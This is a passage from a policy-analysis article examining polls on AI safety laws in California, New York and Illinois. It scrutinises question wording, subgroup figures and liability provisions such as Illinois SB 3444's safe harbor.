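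The question still offered a stark choice between strong laws and none, so someone who wanted modest disclosure rules would have had to pick strong laws or say they didn't know. TechEquity also changed the subject slightly in its summary, which says 70% want strong laws to make AI "fair". Fairness suggests discrimination in hiring or housing, while "safe and secure" is closer to what SB 53 deals with.

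In its report, Diffusion sorts Californians into five groups by their attitudes and openly identifies two of them as "our best bet for building momentum". After respondents went through a series of messages, support for privacy protection rose from 81% to 86% and support for civil rights protections from 73% to 80%. Diffusion concludes that knowledge reinforces support. That is a generous reading, since a campaign message isn't the same as knowledge, and the message test in the first SB 1047 poll produced a similar rise.

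The industry's message did well too. Among the "Cautiously Disengaged", the largest of the five groups at 30% of Californians, respondents rated it 63% convincing on average, even though 69% of the group favoured strong laws. Mentioning China also changed answers. Diffusion found that the share of people who thought it important for America to advance AI exceeded the share who thought it unimportant by 20 points, or by 35 points when the question added "before China does". None of the main SB 1047 questions used the China argument, which a well-funded opposition campaign surely would.

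### Where catastrophe ranks among other worries

Klaus and colleagues also showed respondents a list of risks from AI and asked which ones worried them most. People could choose several.

| Risk from AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Intrusion on privacy | 72% |
| Spam or fraud | 65% |
| Misinformation or manipulation | 64% |
| Cybersecurity harms | 61% |
| False content such as deepfakes | 58% |
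| Loss of human control of AI | 56% |
| Influence on elections | 55% |
| Harmful content, such as harassment or hate speech | 53% |
| Job losses from automation | 49% |
| Bias or discrimination | 48% |
| Inaccurate medical information | 48% |
| Made-up answers ("hallucinations") | 47% |
| Help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% |
| Climate and environmental impact | 35% |
| Energy costs of data centers | 35% |

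Weapons of mass destruction, the danger that SB 1047's supporters mentioned most often, came near the bottom. TechEquity found a similar order with a different sample and pollster. Deepfakes came first at 64%, disinformation had 59% and privacy 58%, while 34% picked out the risk of AI taking control of nuclear weapons. (TechEquity's wording leaves it unclear whether that 34% were worried about this or thought it likely.)

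The list format is part of the explanation because it invites comparison. Most people have had a scam call or lost control of some personal data, while nobody they know has been the victim of a weapon designed with AI. In the polls by SB 1047's supporters, by contrast, the pollsters named the catastrophe, and respondents did not have to think of it themselves or weigh it against other dangers.

The Carnegie survey shows how much a list question can understate concern. From the list, 48% chose bias or discrimination, but when YouGov asked separately how concerned people were that AI systems might disfavour disadvantaged groups, 79% were at least somewhat concerned. Only 43% were "very concerned", which is close to the list figure, so choosing a risk from the list seems to indicate strong concern rather than any concern at all. A separate question about weapons would probably find well over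 38% concerned.

Format alone can't explain why weapons ranked low, though. The shares in the table add up to 784%, so the average respondent chose nearly eight of the 15 risks, yet more than six in ten left out weapons. Klaus and colleagues say more information is needed to tell whether the low ranking is a considered judgment or the result of other factors, such as people knowing less about the issue.

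Interpreting the results also depends on which items count as catastrophic, and only the weapons item refers exclusively to a catastrophe. Loss of human control, which many AI researchers regard as the gravest danger, came sixth, ahead of job losses. Some respondents may have been thinking of an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and others of a bank's chatbot that won't transfer them to a person. "Cybersecurity harms", at 61%, could mean a stolen password or an attack on the water supply.

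If 77% of Californians want mandatory safety tests and 38% chose weapons as a top worry, at least 39% want the tests but don't count weapons among their main worries. In August 2024 the director of AIPI called his group's results an "undeniable public mandate" for the strong version of SB 1047, which he said would prevent catastrophic harms. The Carnegie results suggest that the public wanted companies to test their models, but that much of this demand comes from worries about privacy, fraud and deception. SB 53 does little about those problems, so voters who worry about voice-cloning scams, for example, may see little benefit from it.

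More specific rules on everyday harms are popular. DHM Research, a polling firm that describes itself as nonpartisan and independent, surveyed 500 California adults online from April 3 to 13, 2026, with a margin of error of ±4.4 points. Its *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026) lists no outside client. In the survey, 85% supported banning sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, 85% supported labelling political advertisements made or altered with AI, and 84% supported making companies disclose their training data. Strong support ranged from 61% for disclosure to 74% for the deepfake ban. Respondents heard no arguments against any of these rules, so the totals probably overstate support, but strong support for the ban is still well above the 57% who strongly agreed with safety tests in the Carnegie survey.

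### Little trust in whoever writes the rules

Californians may want AI laws without trusting the government that would write them. In TechEquity's survey, 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not, compared with 32% and 64% for the federal government. Diffusion describes this as a clear mandate for state-led regulation, citing a nine-point advantage for the state. That figure is the difference between the two governments' net trust, which is trust minus distrust. The share who trust the state is only three points higher, and a majority distrusts each government.

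A poll by the University of California, Berkeley's Citrin Center and Possibility Lab, in partnership with Politico, reached a similar result. It asked whom respondents would trust to make good policy decisions about developing and regulating AI. Neither party, nor the state or federal government, got above 50%, Amy Lerman of the Possibility Lab told Politico. Verasight surveyed 1,445 registered voters from July 28 to August 12, 2025, with an estimated error of ±2.6 points. The California Constitution Center provided part of the funding. The poll also covered unrelated state issues (Nieves, 2025, *California voters still support high-speed rail*).

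Republicans were about as likely to trust technology companies (58%) as the federal government (59%), then run by Donald Trump. Democrats were less likely to trust the companies (43%), but much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government or their own party. These figures can be consistent with TechEquity's finding that only 18% would leave AI to the companies, because the Berkeley question didn't ask anyone to choose. A voter can believe that a company would make sensible decisions and still want a law in case it doesn't.

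Distrust of government could work for or against a bill like SB 1047. In its poll, the Chamber had warned of "state bureaucrats" with too much power over companies, and a new state agency was the least popular part of the original bill. Some participants in TechEquity's two focus groups feared instead that the companies and their lobbyists would end up controlling any commission the state created. With only 21 participants, the focus groups can't show how common each view is. They suggest that some people who dislike a new agency want tougher regulation, and that removing the agency would not win them over.

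Californians are also divided over which government should act. DHM Research found that 42% wanted California to lead in setting AI rules even if they differed from national standards, 38% wanted mostly national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and 20% were unsure. The 4-point gap between the first two has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so they are effectively tied. California had a clear lead in the 2024 poll that Dean Ball helped to write, but that question specified that Congress remained inactive. DHM's question included the best short argument for each side and did not mention Congress.

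Californians were much less divided over the rules themselves. DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work* (2026) reports that its three proposals had broad support in both parties and among both AI users and non-users. A state lawmaker could therefore expect more public resistance to the claim that California should act alone than to most of an AI bill's provisions.

### Jobs and data centers

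*Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2025), an October PPIC survey funded by the Miller and Irvine foundations, found that 49% of employed Californians expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, while about 10% expected an increase. Fewer, 32%, were very or somewhat concerned that they could lose their own job or some of their hours because of AI. Two other surveys asked different questions and found similar levels of concern. In the Carnegie survey, 31% were concerned about losing their own job within three years, and 37% of workers told DHM Research that AI could replace their job.

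Emerson College Polling surveyed 1,000 likely voters on February 13 and 14, 2026, with a margin of error of ±3 points. The college and the broadcaster Nexstar Media sponsored the poll. According to The Dallas Express' *AI Job Losses Loom Large for 63% of Voters*, 63% thought AI would reduce jobs in their industry and about 8% thought it would add some. The 63% is 14 points higher than PPIC's figure from four months earlier, but the two figures don't measure a trend because PPIC asked only people with jobs, while Emerson asked likely voters, many of them presumably retired.

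Pollsters have also asked about data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In Emerson College Polling's *California 2026 Poll* (2026), 47% of likely voters opposed having a data center in or near their community and 24% favored it. Opposition rose with education, from 29% of those with a high school degree to 62% of those with a postgraduate degree. Less than five months later, PPIC's *Californians and the Environment* (2026) put opposition at 77% of likely voters and 73% of all adults. PPIC interviewed 1,578 adults, including 1,003 likely voters, from June 29 to July 6. The Miller and Packard foundations and the Windy Hill Fund paid for the survey, according to PPIC's *Environment a Factor in Governor’s Race, US House Races* (2026).

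Most of this 30-point gap disappears when people who were neutral or had no opinion are excluded. They made up 29% of Emerson's sample, while almost everyone in PPIC's survey chose a side. Among those who chose a side, opposition was 66% in Emerson's poll and 78% in PPIC's. The remaining 12 points could reflect the wording, the method or a real change in opinion during months of news about local disputes. In both polls, most Californians with a view don't want a data center nearby, and in PPIC's survey more than six in ten people in each party were opposed.

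A voter who opposes a data center may be thinking of electricity bills, water or the view from their home, and have no opinion about frontier models. In PPIC's survey, 63% agreed that they were worried about the environmental impact of building more data centers. In the Carnegie survey a year earlier, however, AI's climate impact and the energy costs of data centers had tied for last place among the 15 worries. Carnegie asked people to pick their greatest concerns about AI in general, while PPIC asked about a single concern in a survey on the environment. The contrast is another sign of how much a risk's apparent importance depends on the question.

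### AI among the state's other problems

Few Californians, if any, name AI when pollsters ask about the state's most important problem. AI was not among the answers PPIC recorded in May 2026, and the share of respondents whose answers fell outside its categories rounded to zero. DHM Research's April 2026 list includes traffic and schools, each mentioned by fewer than 1%, but not AI. At most, the 3% whose answers were recorded as "other" could have named it. The cost of living came first in both surveys. Some of the people who said "the economy" or "jobs" may have had AI in mind.

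Many more voters would very likely say AI matters to their vote if asked directly, as PPIC's questions on the environment show. In May, about 2% of likely voters named the environment, pollution or global warming as the most important issue facing Californians. In PPIC's July survey on environmental policy, 85% of likely voters said the candidates' positions on the environment were important in deciding their vote for governor, and 48% said they were very important.

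## New York 2025: the 84% figure for the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and campaigners urging her to sign it told her that 84% of New Yorkers supported its goals, a figure from a single online poll.

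### What Hochul signed

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety plan, keep detailed records of its tests and put in place "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

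Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December she proposed replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to California's SB 53. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards, and Hochul did so on December 19. The agreed rewrite became law on March 27, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full timeline).

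The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost the test that based coverage on a company's spending on computing power. The main duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little. In return, the sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and won a new state office to oversee the law. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", while City & State ran the headline *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

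The final text does not protect whistleblowers, although Crowell & Moring list this protection among the requirements that the three states' laws share. Legislators dropped it, along with a yearly outside audit, before they passed the bill in June. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes both removals to the rewrite.

### A poll without a published question

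The 84% figure appeared on June 9, three days before the legislature voted, in Shelter's *NEW POLL* (2025), an article that the political news site Empire Report labelled "sponsored content". Matthew Shelter heads the polling firm Beacon Research and has long worked for the committee that helps elect Democrats to the New York Assembly. Beacon interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from May 15 to 20. Shelter reported that 84% supported the act and 8% opposed it.

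The label suggests that somebody paid to place the article, but it doesn't show who paid for the interviews. Shelter doesn't name a client or print the question, and Beacon doesn't appear to have published either elsewhere. Beacon has been part of more open polling as the Democratic half of the team that polls for Fox News. Fox News (2026) published the topline and crosstabs of a national survey that Beacon helped run a year later, with respondents drawn at random from the voter file. Shelter doesn't explain how Beacon recruited its New York respondents, but gives a "credibility interval" of ±3.5 points, a term that pollsters mostly use for non-random online samples.

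Shelter's description of the bill is the best available guide to the poll question. In that description, companies would have to test their most advanced systems for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid or automated crime, before releasing them. If the tests found serious threats, companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. This description is very close to the question that SB 1047's supporters put to Californians in May 2024, which used the same phrase about safeguards, gave no opposing argument and drew 77% support. If Beacon adapted that question, 84% support in New York is not surprising. The resemblance doesn't show who commissioned the poll, because anyone could have copied the California wording.

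In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a group of organizations had already warned legislative leaders of obstacles to innovation and unworkable burdens on developers. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, had also argued that developers could not foresee every harm and would probably keep their advanced models out of New York. Shelter mentions none of these objections. In California, support was 62% in the poll that gave both sides' arguments and used a question that a critic helped write.

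Shelter wrote to persuade legislators and called the poll a "political opportunity" for them. Care2's petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* then repeated the description of the bill almost word for word and added that 84% of New Yorkers "support the bill's goals". It supplied a letter to Hochul with the same sentence. Neither text names Beacon or gives the date of the interviews. Still, claiming support for the bill's goals is arguably fairer than claiming support for the act itself, as Shelter did, since most respondents had probably never heard of the act.

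In December, more than 150 New York parents supported the bill in a letter organized by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and another group, without citing the 84% figure or any other poll. They wrote that the bill would keep a company from releasing a model that, for instance, "encourages self-harm in minors". But they left out the bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and most cases of a chatbot harming a child would fall far below it. The parents argued for a catastrophic-risk bill by citing the kind of everyday harm that worried Californians more than weapons did.

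### The bill described and the law that followed

| | Shelter's description | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | before release, for catastrophic risks | procedure in the safety plan, with records kept | as the company's own plan provides, with a summary published at release |
| Safeguards | "reasonable", if tests find serious threats | "appropriate", before release | those in the company's own plan |
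| Ban on unsafe releases | not mentioned | yes | no |
| Incident reports | not mentioned | within 72 hours | within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Attorney general | could hold companies accountable | up to $10 million, then $30 million | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | not mentioned | no | yes |

Shelter's description fits the June bill fairly well, apart from the power grid example. Under the bill, a blackout counted only if an AI model caused it more or less by itself, or if someone caused it with one of the listed weapons. The definition would probably not have covered a hacker who blacked out a city with a chatbot's help. The description also omits the bill's strictest rule, the ban on unsafe releases, and whether mentioning that ban would have raised or lowered support is hard to guess.

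The final law is further from what Shelter described. The New York State Senate's text of the rewrite requires a large developer to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its plan, but the law sets no minimum standard for the plan's safeguards. A respondent who wanted the state to make companies fix dangerous models might see this as a much weaker law. The law also adds a state office, paid for by the developers, and a new agency had been the least popular part of SB 1047.

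Legislators did not yet have the June text when the interviews took place. According to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), the Assembly amended its version of the bill on May 16, the second day of interviewing, and again on June 9, the day Shelter's article appeared. The Senate's original text required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers, and its first amended version kept both. The 84% therefore measures, at most, support for the idea of testing powerful AI systems and making companies deal with the results.

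### Do the subgroup figures add up?

Shelter also reported support by region, party and race. A poll's total must equal the average of its groups, weighted by their size, so readers can check these figures against the 84%. The shares of the electorate in this table are round-number assumptions, because Shelter doesn't give the make-up of the sample.

| Groups | Reported support | Assumed share of voters | Weighted average |
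|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, suburbs, upstate | 87%, 82%, 83% | 40%, 25%, 35% | 84% |
| Democrats, Republicans, unaffiliated | 87%, 82%, 71% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 82% |
| White, Black, Hispanic | 90%, 97%, 79% | 60%, 15%, 15% | 89% |

The regional figures fit. The party figures come out slightly low, but they would fit if only about a tenth of the sample was unaffiliated. The racial figures are harder to explain. With the assumed shares, the three groups contribute

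0.60 × 90 + 0.15 × 97 + 0.15 × 79 = 80.4 points

to the total. The other 10% of voters, who are Asian American, belong to another group or didn't give their race, would have to contribute the remaining 3.6 points. That means only 36% of them supported the act, or about 45% if every published figure was rounded in the most helpful direction. Either would be far below the 79% among Hispanic voters, the lowest of the three published figures.

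Different assumptions make the 84% average somewhat easier to explain. If the remaining group made up 20% of the sample and white voters only 50%, support in the remaining group would need to be 63%. If there were no remaining group, more than half of the sample would have to be Hispanic to bring the average down to 84%.

The assumed shares can be checked against a Siena College Research Institute (2025) poll of 805 registered New York voters, conducted from May 12 to 15, in which 43% said things were on the right track. Weighting Siena's party figures by the shares above also gives 43%, and its figures for white, Black and Latino voters average between 44% and 45%. The average of Beacon's racial figures differs from its total by more than five points.

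The total and the subgroup figures come from the same answers, so an unusual set of Black respondents would shift both. Small subgroups therefore cannot explain the mismatch, even though a representative sample of this size would include only about 150 Black voters. A misprint could explain it. If white support was really 82%, for example, the figures would fit with 84% support in the remaining group. Or that group may have been much less supportive. Only the crosstabs could show which explanation is right. The mismatch does not prove that the 84% is wrong, but it is a good reason not to quote the racial figures.

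### Would 64% reward a candidate?

Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for backing the act. In the poll, 64% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports it, and 4% said less likely. This kind of question overstates the effect on votes, but campaigns like it because it seems to show that an opinion will change how people vote.

Respondents who like a bill tend to say they are "more likely" to vote for candidates who support it, even if they have voted for the same party all their lives. Survey researchers call this response substitution, which means answering an easier or more appealing question (do I like this bill?) instead of the one the pollster asked (would it change my vote?).

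An honest answer can also mean very little. A loyal Democrat whose chance of voting for the Democratic candidate rises from 96% to 98% is more likely to do so, and so is a Republican whose chance rises from 2% to 4%. Suppose the 64% all became two percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate, and the 4% became two points less likely. The candidate's expected share of the vote would rise by

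0.64 × 2 − 0.04 × 2 = 1.2 points.

A change of this size could decide a close race, but it is far smaller than a 60-point advantage. The true change might be larger or smaller, and there is no way to tell which from this question.

The question also gives only one fact about an imaginary candidate, who has no party, record or opponent. Voters rarely face such a choice. Nearly every state senator voted for the RAISE Act, so most incumbents of either party could claim the same credit with voters.

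When AIPI asked Californians a similar question about SB 1047, nearly half said it would make no difference. Shelter does not report whether Beacon offered that answer. Another Beacon result also suggests that support was shallower than 84% sounds. Only 60% of voters believed the act would make families safer, so at least 24% supported it without saying it would.

The question is still a useful indication of whether supporting the act would help or hurt a legislator. Opponents could express their dislike by answering "less likely" just as easily as supporters could answer "more likely", yet only 4% of respondents did so, half the share who opposed the act. This could somewhat reassure legislators who feared that voting yes would lose them their seats, at least until an opposing campaign began to advertise. "More likely" was also the most common answer in California, where respondents had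 heard the case against the bill. Neither poll can show how many votes a candidate would gain, though Bores's later run for Congress offered a chance to find out.

### New Yorkers on AI itself

New Yorkers are far more divided about AI than about the RAISE Act as Beacon presented it. Siena College Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* reports a survey of 810 state residents from March 3 to 14, 2026. In it, 43% said AI's disadvantages were too great, 37% said its advantages outweighed them, and 19% didn't know. The poll's margin of error is ±3.6 points, including the effect of weighting, but the margin on the difference between the first two answers is about ±6.4, so the six-point gap could be chance.

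Siena's release includes no question about regulation, so it can't be used to check the 84%. The two polls also covered different populations, ten months apart. Still, they suggest that support for safety rules extends well beyond people who think AI does more harm than good. If both polls had surveyed the same New Yorkers, at least 41% would have supported the act without saying that AI's disadvantages were too great. A legislator would be wrong to take the 84% as a sign of public hostility to AI.

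Siena's poll also found more undecided people than Beacon's. Two-thirds of the residents Siena polled had used an AI chatbot, and 44% used one at least weekly, yet nearly one in five couldn't say whether AI's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. In Beacon's poll, only 8% neither supported nor opposed the RAISE Act, though probably few respondents had read the bill.

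## Illinois 2026: opposition to exempting AI companies from liability

The safety bills in California and New York gave AI developers new duties. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a senior Democrat in the Illinois Senate, introduced a bill that would mainly have protected developers from lawsuits. Under Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444), a developer that met some conditions about safety documents would not have had to pay damages to people injured in the worst AI disasters if it had merely been careless. OpenAI testified in favour. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, opposed the exemption and said its own polling found that 90% of people in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. No statewide poll on the California or New York bills had found agreement that broad.

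### What SB 3444 would have done

Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer's protection depended on four questions:

1. Was it a frontier model? The model had to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power to train. Either was enough.
2. Was it a "critical harm"? At least 100 people had to be dead or seriously injured, or property damage had to reach $1 billion. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways: through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.
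3. Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly? If so, it had no protection.
4. Had the developer published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on its risk assessments at release?

Press coverage tended to leave out part of the fourth question. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax, reproduced WIRED's summary, in which a developer only had to publish its reports. The bill was somewhat stricter, because the developer also had to follow the protocol. But this duty ended when the model was released, so a company that later neglected to monitor its model could apparently have kept its protection. The bill also set no minimum standard for the tests and safeguards in a protocol.

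A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee the model differing materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify for the exemption by complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. If California's SB 53 counted, the largest developers might have been exempt in Illinois without doing anything new.

The Illinois bill defined critical harm almost the same way as the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025. The high threshold limited what the state could forbid under the RAISE Act, but in Illinois it limited which harms companies could avoid liability for. A developer might have been shielded from the usual lawsuits if its model contributed to 100 deaths, but not if it contributed to 99.

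### One disaster under two sets of rules

Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model. It publishes a protocol in which it promises to test for chemical weapons risks and install a filter to block dangerous requests. The company does both, but an engineer sets up the filter so that it only works in English, and nobody checks other languages. A man uses the model in another language to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people.

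Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss. They might not succeed. The company would argue that the killer was responsible and that he could have found the recipe elsewhere. The families would reply that a careful company would have tested the filter in other languages, and that this company plainly foresaw the danger because it mentioned it in its own protocol. If each death led to a claim of $5 million, the claims would total $750 million, and even a one-in-three chance of losing would cost the company $250 million on average, which gives it a strong reason to pay for better tests.

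Under SB 3444, the families would probably lose however careless the company had been. The model and the number of deaths both meet the bill's criteria, and the company published its protocol and followed it. The company also did not act recklessly, which broadly means going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk. The families could still sue the killer, but the killer is unlikely to have $750 million.

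Different facts could change the result. An email showing that executives knew about the faulty filter before release could prove recklessness. If the company had promised in its protocol to test the filter in 20 languages and then skipped those tests, it would not have followed the protocol. A vaguer protocol would have avoided this problem, so the bill gave companies a reason to promise less. If the attack had killed 60 people instead of 150, the company could have faced claims of $300 million rather than owing nothing.

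Some branches of liability law are stricter than negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*) that fault typically does not matter for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Under such a rule, the families would not need to prove carelessness, but it is far from settled whether courts would apply it to the release of an AI model. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators elsewhere write bills that would increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a weak requirement.

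### The case for limiting liability

The best argument for some limit on liability is that a general-purpose model has millions of users and its developer cannot foresee everything they will do with it. A jury that has just heard about 150 deaths may mistake bad luck for carelessness. The claims from one attack could also exceed everything the company owns. Liability beyond that amount cannot make the company more careful, because it would already be bankrupt, but the threat might keep a model that speeds up medical research off the market. A conditional exemption would give developers a clear standard to meet and a reason to publish their safety plans. OpenAI made a brief version of this case to WIRED, saying that SB 3444's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

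These are good reasons to limit liability in some way, but weaker reasons to pass SB 3444. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear power companies' liability for accidents, but it also required them to carry insurance, and they now contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement or fund, so the 150 families would have borne the loss themselves.

Another common argument is about small companies. At a hearing on a separate chatbot bill, a speaker named Kahn said that strict and broad liability could disproportionately hurt small technology firms (Beecher Local, *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire*, 2026). That may be true for chatbots, which small firms also build, but SB 3444 protected only companies that train very large models.

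Another Illinois state senator, Rachel Ventura, proposed a bill, SB 3502, that would have exposed AI developers to class actions, in which many injured people sue together. She told the AI policy publication Transformer that some worry about being sued might make companies do more research before releasing products (*AI's next big blue battleground*).

### Where the 90% comes from

Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, gave the 90% figure to WIRED in April 2026. He said the question was whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and he described the respondents only as people in Illinois. Transformer had earlier reported what is almost certainly the same poll. Impact Research, a firm that mostly polls for Democrats, conducted it in February for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 1047.

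Neither group appears to have published the question, the exact dates, the number of respondents or how the pollster reached them. The 90% figure might also leave out Republicans, because Transformer gives results for Democrats and independents and then says that nine in ten of "those voters" opposed an exemption.

If it does, the figure for the whole state is probably lower, though still a majority. Suppose Republicans are a third of Illinois voters. Opponents of an exemption among the other two-thirds would make up 60% of all voters, even if every Republican wanted one. A more realistic guess uses the party gap in AIPI's August 2024 poll on SB 1047, in which 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported the bill. With the same 15-point gap in Illinois, 75% of Republicans and 85% of all voters would oppose an exemption.

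The question's wording is a much bigger source of uncertainty about the 90% result than sampling error. Even with only 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about ±4 points before weighting. At most 10% of respondents favoured an exemption or had no opinion, which is very few for a subject most people have never considered. Perhaps the pollster offered no "not sure" option, or described the exemption in a way that made the answer obvious.

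The poll is therefore good evidence that a bare exemption for AI companies is unpopular in Illinois, but it tells us little about voters' views of SB 3444. Cunningham had introduced that bill the same month, and few voters can have known about it.

In the same poll, 59% of Democrats and 56% of independents wanted more regulation of major technology companies, while 85% of the two groups combined wanted legislation on catastrophic risks from AI. So at least a quarter of the combined group wanted such legislation without saying they wanted more regulation of technology companies. Wisor told Transformer that about 90% of legislators' constituents wanted them to advance AI safety policy, but the closest figure Transformer reports is the 85%, which covers only Democrats and independents.

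### "Exempt" or "protected if"

A pollster could describe SB 3444 fairly in at least two ways:

- "Should the state exempt AI companies from liability for disasters caused by their models?"
- "Should people be able to sue an AI company over a disaster if it published and followed a safety plan and did not act recklessly, or should the law protect such a company?"

More people would probably support protection if asked the second question, because it describes a company that has done something to deserve it. The first question gives no reason for protection, and the word "exempt" suggests a favour that nobody else gets. Neither Illinois group has reported testing both versions, so this prediction is based on how people generally answer such questions, and the difference might be 5 points or 40.

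More detail could also make protection less popular. Neither version mentions that the disaster must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which seems to be the part of WIRED's report that shocked people. The readers who commented on Miller's post could see the conditions and were still hostile. One asked why anyone would support immunity for catastrophic harm. People who comment on a political news site are not typical voters, but their reactions suggest that an accurate description wouldn't necessarily win support for the bill.

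Another reader thought the bill would stop people from suing OpenAI over revenge pornography made with its models. It would not have, because such cases fall far below the threshold. Respondents who heard only the word "exempt" could easily have made the same mistake, in which case the poll partly measured opposition to something SB 3444 did not do.

### Liability in other polls

In other published poll questions, clear but smaller majorities supported holding AI companies liable. The most useful question is in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), because the progressive campaign group released the full wording. For that poll, the Bullfinch Group interviewed 1,700 registered voters nationwide online from September 6 to 11, 2025, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Of those voters, 62% thought people should be able to hold AI developers or the companies using their systems liable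 for damages, 20% thought Congress should protect AI companies from liability, and 18% were unsure.

The two options covered different kinds of harm. The option favouring lawsuits concerned people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations", while the option favouring protection concerned unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". A campaign group attached the most frightening example to the position it opposed and gave no reason for holding that position, yet one in five voters still chose it. Excluding unsure respondents, 76% favoured liability, 14 points below the Illinois figure.

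Support for prevention was higher among the same voters, 79% of whom said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That question offered no opposing statement, so the 17-point difference may come from the format. But the difference fits AIPI's August 2024 poll in California, in which few respondents wanted to rely on liability after the harm. Most people seem to want the right to sue to supplement safety rules, not replace them.

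Before Illinois took up the subject, 73% of voters nationally said AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create, according to AIPI's release *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. But the question covered harms of every size, and the result does not show what voters think of protecting a company that has met certain conditions.

### OpenAI changes its position

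OpenAI had mostly opposed state bills that might increase its liability, so its support for SB 3444 was a change of approach, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* pointed out. Anthropic opposed the bill within days of WIRED's report. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told Fortune that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is somewhat overstated, since the bill didn't protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports.

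In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved Illinois towards common national standards, and that people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of her testimony.

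This is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish a protocol or work with a federal agency. Those steps were only ways to qualify for protection from lawsuits, so without the safe harbor there would have been almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI acted on its new position by joining Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261.

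SB 3444 never reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline four times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22.

### SB 315 and its yearly audits

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in the last week of May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The two bills called for similar documents from developers but used them very differently. The right-hand column follows the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

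| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | voluntary, in return for protection | compulsory for large developers from 2028 |
| Who checks that the company followed it | a court, if victims sue | an outside auditor every year from 2028 |
| Penalty for ignoring the plan | loss of protection | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Lawsuits by injured people | blocked if the developer met the conditions | same as before |

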